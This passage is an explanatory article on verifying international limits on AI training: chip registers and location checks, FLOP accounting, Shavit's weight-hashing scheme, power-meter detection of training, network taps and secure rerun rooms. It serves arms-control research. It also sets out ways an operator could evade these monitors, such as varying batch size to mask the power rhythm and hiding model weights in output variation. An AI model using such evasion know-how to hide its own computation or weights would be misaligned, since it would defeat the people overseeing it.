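Like location checks, seals and cameras work only on things inspectors already know about. Monitoring can also stop, as it did in June 2022, when Iran removed cameras that monitored workshops making centrifuge parts. The IAEA later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had made. Inspectors could still count the machines at declared plants, but they could not tell whether Iran had sent others elsewhere.

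### A chip that does not answer

The bill's strictest option would have a GPU signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America. A chip that stays off the outside network would send no signal, and the lack of a signal would not show whether the chip was hidden, broken, in storage or already recycled.

A chip's silence is still useful to inspectors if the chip is on a register. Suppose a state has declared a million chips and 2 percent are normally silent because of faults, repairs or storage. If the state moved 10,000 to a hidden site, the number of silent chips would rise from 20,000 to 30,000, which an inspectorate should notice. It could then ask to see a random sample of the silent chips. Since a third of them would be missing, a sample of ten would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one that the owner could not produce (1 − (2/3)^10).

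This works only if owners have to keep dead chips until an inspector has seen them. Otherwise the state could claim to have scrapped all 30,000. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses this by counting a broken chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. A state could also move chips out slowly enough to stay within the normal variation, so inspectors would have to investigate individual chips that stop responding as well as the total.

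Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. If the chip enforced the licence and stopped working without regular renewal, its owner could no longer gain by keeping it from communicating. Such a chip would have something close to the kill switch that Nvidia opposes. Governments joining an agreement would also need to be confident that no government could use the switch to shut down another's data centers.

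Neither measure would help with chips made before the requirement began, which include most of the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably taken to China. An undeclared factory could also leave the feature out of its chips. If a chip is missing from the register, the landmarks aren't set up to check for its replies, so nobody would notice that it never sent any. And a registered chip can be in the right building and answer every challenge while it is being used for a forbidden training run.

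## Checking what chips have computed

To catch a forbidden training run on registered chips, inspectors need evidence about the computing as well as the hardware. Stock verification checks how many chips exist, who holds them and where they are, while flow verification checks what they have computed over time. An agreement that only capped the number of chips each state could own would need only stock verification, but one that let states keep their chips and limited training, like the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would need both.

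A cap on chips is easier to check than a limit on training, because inspectors can count chips at any time, but it also restricts people who want chips for weather forecasts or medical research. A limit on training restricts only the forbidden work, but inspectors have to verify an activity that leaves almost nothing behind. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification lists three ways to do this: data centers log what their chips do, inspectors rerun some of the logged work on hardware they trust, or inspectors infer the type of work from outside measurements such as power draw.

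### Adding up the computation

Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary records in order to bill their customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that they use these records to report each customer's total computation twice a year:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to check a whole data center. Inspectors add up all the work they have verified and compare the total with what the chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, the chips had no room for a secret training run.

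This is a material balance in FLOP, and it has the same weakness as the nuclear version. The hypothetical data center with 10,000 H100s can perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month, ten times the draft treaty's limit for one run. A 10 percent error in its accounts could therefore hide a forbidden run every month, as could a 1 percent error at a data center with 100,000 chips.

Honest accounts may be off by more than that. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives an example in which an operator reports a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who assumed without checking that repeated calculations explained such a gap could miss a secret run five times over the limit.

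### Shavit's fingerprints

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023; Chinchilla is a language model) presents an early and detailed proposal for checking what chips have computed. The proposal relies on the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts at every step. During training, each chip holds some of the weights in its memory.

Under Shavit's scheme, software built into the chip would occasionally pause it at random and copy the weights. The chip would then compute a hash of the copy, a short string of digits that identifies it. Anyone with the same data can compute the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data, or in practice find different data that produce it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could load a harmless model just beforehand.

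The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would select chips at random, read their stored hashes and ask for the transcript that accounted for each one. They would then rerun parts of the training to check that it produced the hashed weights. Rerunning all of it would take as much compute as the original run.

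Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run, *n* random checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

When *f* is 1 percent, about 230 checks give a 90 percent chance of catching the run if every chip in it recorded evidence. In Shavit's example, each chip copies its weights once every ten days on average, so about 5 percent of the chips in a 30-day run would have no copy from that run. This raises the number of checks needed to about 240.

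The table gives Shavit's estimates of how many H100s inspectors would have to check each year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

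As the world's stock of chips grows, a run of a given size uses a smaller share of it, so inspectors have to check more chips. Assuming chips faster than the H100, Shavit calculated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could look for runs of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. But the draft treaty's limit is ten times lower, and the world probably had about 40 million H100-equivalents by September 2026. With that limit and stock, Shavit's assumptions imply about 3 million checks a year, which would take 3,000 inspectors.

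The scheme also has technical gaps. Shavit found no straightforward way to determine on the chip itself whether it was training a model or simulating the climate. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only chips that their owner allowed inspectors to monitor. A state with unlimited access to its own chips could also tamper with the recording software, so Shavit wanted inspectors to physically examine chips for damage.

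Chips made by a rival are a harder problem because their maker could have built in a weakness. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Recent proposals therefore rely more on equipment outside the AI chip, such as a power meter.

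### Training in the power signal

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether a meter measuring a datacentre's power could distinguish training from inference, which is answering users' requests with a finished model. In each training step, which lasts about a second, the chips process a batch of data at high power, then exchange results at roughly 30 percent lower power. Because thousands of chips do this together, the whole building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. During inference, requests arrive at irregular times, so the rhythm largely disappears.

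The researchers had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power signal. They took the training pattern from an earlier model based on published measurements and built their own model of inference. Each simulated data center ran one main job, either training or inference, alongside eight small training jobs.

They cut the signal into 300-second windows and divided each window into overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame, their program calculated how strongly the power varied at each frequency. It then looked for a strong frequency that persisted from frame to frame. The program let this frequency drift slowly, because slow or overheated chips can change the length of a step.

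When the operator did not try to hide training, the program detected it in at least 96 percent of the windows where it occurred and raised a false alarm in 1 percent of windows without training. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

A day has 288 windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window would still produce about three false alarms a day at a single site. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from successive windows and limited false alarms to 0.1 percent for the whole period of observation.

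They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, such as adding random pauses or mixing in other work. Only varying the batch size, which is how much data the chips process in each step, worked well. The most effective version hid training in 73 percent of windows. It did not slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient, because very large batches improve a model less for the same amount of data. In a small test, the operator needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model. Another version hid training in only 55 percent of windows and needed 267 percent more computation.

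For 1,000 H100s at 40 percent use, a 93 percent penalty would lengthen a run of 10^24 FLOP from 29 days to about 56, which would also give inspectors more time to watch. Over a simulated day, the program caught 87 percent of the runs that used the more effective method and all the runs that used the other.

The 87 percent figure probably overstates how well inspectors would do. Training was hardest to detect when it ran at about 0.9 to 1.3 steps a second, and the researchers drew the rate at random from a wider range. If all the undetected runs were in that band, about a third of the runs in it went undetected. An operator who knew this could try to choose a rate in the band. Nearly all of the undetected runs would have escaped even with longer monitoring.

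Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They measured the overhead of hiding a training run on a model with only 30 million parameters, and that overhead may differ for large models. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents, can have a similar rhythm. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth the signal entirely, although inspectors could then meter the battery. The method also does not measure the size of a run, so if the agreement allowed small training runs at a site, an alarm would not show that the operator had exceeded the limit.

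A power meter could tell inspectors where to look more closely. Reconstructing the work itself requires the data.

### Taps, hashes and reruns

Cankaya, of MIRI, proposes recording the data that passes in and out of a group of AI servers. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. To protect the operator's secrets, the tap would send inspectors only hashes of the traffic, while the operator kept the full data. Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes and demand the data behind them. If the operator had altered or deleted any of that data, it would no longer match the hashes.

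Even then, the inspectors would not see the data. The checks would take place inside the data center, in a secure room with no other connection to the outside.

1. The inspectors send in a random selection of hashes.
2. The operator supplies the matching data and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. At least three sets of computers check the data against the hashes and rerun the work. The operator trusts one set, the inspectors trust another and a third party trusts the last.
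4. The computers compare their results. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides receive the same copy.

An AI processor that reruns the work would not know what answer the operator had claimed, so it could not simply return that answer.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The operator and the inspectors each need to know that the other has not tampered with the device, so the design uses optical splitters, in which two glass fibers touch and share the light. The operator can use one to see exactly what the device sends the inspectors. The gateway would also change the timing of outgoing data and overwrite spare fields in the network traffic, because the operator could hide messages in either.

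With this record, inspectors could apply the same sampling formula to the hashes. If the operator had misreported 0.1 percent of them, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

A tap on the outside cables is meant to stop the operator from sending out a finished model unnoticed, but it does not directly detect a secret training run inside the building. Stopping the model from getting out is difficult because the operator can hide information in a language model's ordinary answers. Repeated runs of a model can differ slightly, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which the operator can use to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way. At that rate, an operator could send out an 810-gigabyte model, the size of the largest Llama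 3, in less than two days.

Inspectors could close most of this channel if reruns reproduced the original answers exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that exact reproduction is already possible for inference under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for it. But an employee could also carry the model out on a disk, so guards would have to control what people took out of the building.

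Checking training directly would take more equipment. Inspectors would have to put all the chips used for a training run inside one monitored perimeter, or tap the much faster internal network that connects them.

### How ready the system is

As of December 2026, the complete system appears to be a design with some tested parts. When Cankaya and colleagues published the gateway in June, they had simulated part of it in software but not built it. They expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Similar equipment already monitors stock exchanges, and other researchers have built a device that removes hidden messages from traffic at 100 gigabits a second. Nobody has shown that the complete system could withstand a determined government.

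*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says inspectors would need to do any one of three things to substantially slow secret training at a site that claimed to do only inference. They could account for more than 95 percent of the computation, erase the chips' memory every few minutes, or use reruns to cut hidden messages to below 0.01 percent of the output's capacity. The author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of these. Cankaya estimates that erasing the working memory of a few hundred chips, by filling it with random data and checking that the data are there, would take tens of minutes, so doing it every few minutes is not yet possible.

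The 95 percent threshold would also be too loose to enforce a fixed limit at a large site. Five percent of what 100,000 H100s can do in a month is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the draft treaty's limit. The threshold would still slow a secret project to a twentieth of its possible speed, which might be enough for an agreement meant to delay dangerous models.

False alarms are another unsolved problem. Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If an accidental fault caused a mismatch in one rerun in a million, inspectors would face several unexplained mismatches every day, and a cheating operator could blame a real violation on the same kind of fault. The two sides would have to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, and Cankaya does not specify that procedure.

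Inspectors might not need the secure room if operators could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation followed the rules without revealing the data. In a later update, Cankaya wrote that these proofs were closer to practical use than the draft had assumed. But *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a different way to check training, describes current proof systems as computationally demanding and difficult to use for large models.

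Interest in the field has grown quickly. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss reruns, sensors and proofs. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering company Amodo argues that such tools would let the US and China slow AI development without relying on trust. Amodo is also testing network taps and ways to erase memory.

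AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could start without most of this technology. Inspectors would work beside a company's staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand. This could begin much sooner, and hiding a large training run from resident inspectors would be hard. But a government that feared espionage might refuse to give a rival's inspectors that much access. Hashes and sealed rooms are used mainly to protect secrets.

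### Why the record has to come first

Inspectors at Yongbyon could take useful swipe samples in a building that nobody had prepared for inspection, because the isotopes in the dust were evidence of the work done there.

A chip keeps no lasting record of what it has computed. As *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out, the material it processes is data. New data replace the old when the chip moves on to another job.

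Inspectors therefore have to record power use and network traffic as they happen. They cannot recover the pattern of power use during training from a monthly electricity bill, since Kimpson and colleagues found that averaging the readings over a single second cut detection to 32 percent. If nobody hashed the network traffic at the time, an operator could produce a copy later, but inspectors could not tell whether it was complete.

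Once inspectors have the hashes, they can check the record years later, provided the operator has to keep the data. They could also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating operator would have to evade detection by programs that do not exist yet. A sample from a nuclear site can also be rechecked later, but it can reveal work done before any inspector arrived. If an AI agreement took effect in January and inspectors installed the taps in June, the hypothetical data center could perform 50 times the draft treaty's limit unrecorded in the months between.

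### A finished model as late evidence

If inspectors arrive after a training run and find the model on a disk, they can count its parameters and test what it can do. An advanced model might contradict a state's declaration that it had none, much as a grain of highly enriched uranium can contradict a nuclear declaration.

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation went into training it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 1.4 trillion tokens, and about 6 × 10^24 to train on 15 trillion. Both models would take up the same disk space, but only the second would exceed the draft treaty's limit. Tests of ability would help to tell them apart, but better algorithms can produce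 the same ability with less computation.

Inspectors would also struggle to establish when and where the training took place. Weights do not decay like plutonium, and the owner could say that the model came from abroad or predated the agreement. Knowledge of recent events might show that someone had trained it since then, but the owner could attribute this to further training of an existing model, which the draft permits up to 10^23 FLOP.

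Developers can deliberately leave evidence in a model, for example by adding marked examples to the training data and later testing whether the model learned them. *OVIG* notes that such methods can help identify who owns a model or what data went into it, but do not show that the developer followed the declared training process. A state with a secret programme would have no reason to add the marks.

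A stored model is much better evidence if inspectors already have a record from the chips. Under Shavit's scheme, if the weights on a disk matched a hash from a chip, that would show the chip had worked on that model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes attaching a receipt to every intermediate result to record how much computation had gone into it. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the computation. Both methods need equipment in place before the training run starts.

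Finding the model may be the hardest part. Shavit points out that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy it without detection. An owner could therefore delete the copy in the data center and keep another elsewhere, so inspectors would learn very little from finding no model.

### Chips outside the checks

Baker and colleagues split the search for undeclared AI computing into two tasks. Flow checks serve Subgoal 2.A, which is to verify that nobody has made large undeclared use of known data centers. Subgoal 2.B requires a check on the stock, to verify that no state has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that it could use for violations.

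Shavit's sampling formula shows why checking registered chips cannot replace searching for unregistered ones. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, registers 99,000 and uses the other 1,000 for a forbidden run. If inspectors could sample from all the chips, they would normally need about 230 checks to find one of the 1 percent used for the run. But they can sample only from the register, which contains none of those chips. Their chance of catching the run is therefore 1 − (1 − 0)^*n*, which is zero for any number of checks *n*.

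Shavit therefore made monitoring the chip supply chain the third part of the scheme. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues left Subgoal 2.B outside the scope of their gateway. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's draft, objected that the system would fail if a government could build unknown data centers. Cankaya agreed and called chip tracking very important, but treated it as a separate problem that was more political than technical.

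Baker and colleagues add that a state planning to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. The chance of catching it is therefore roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors had a 99 percent chance of detecting a forbidden run at a known data center but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, the state would use a hidden one, and improving detection at known sites to 99.9 percent would make no difference.

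Whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff could help with both tasks, because people who work at a hidden data center know it exists. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the most readily available, though they cannot say how effective they would be against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. Flow checks would also make secret work more expensive. A state that could no longer misuse its declared chips would have to obtain others, power them and find people to run them. Inspectors might discover any of these steps.
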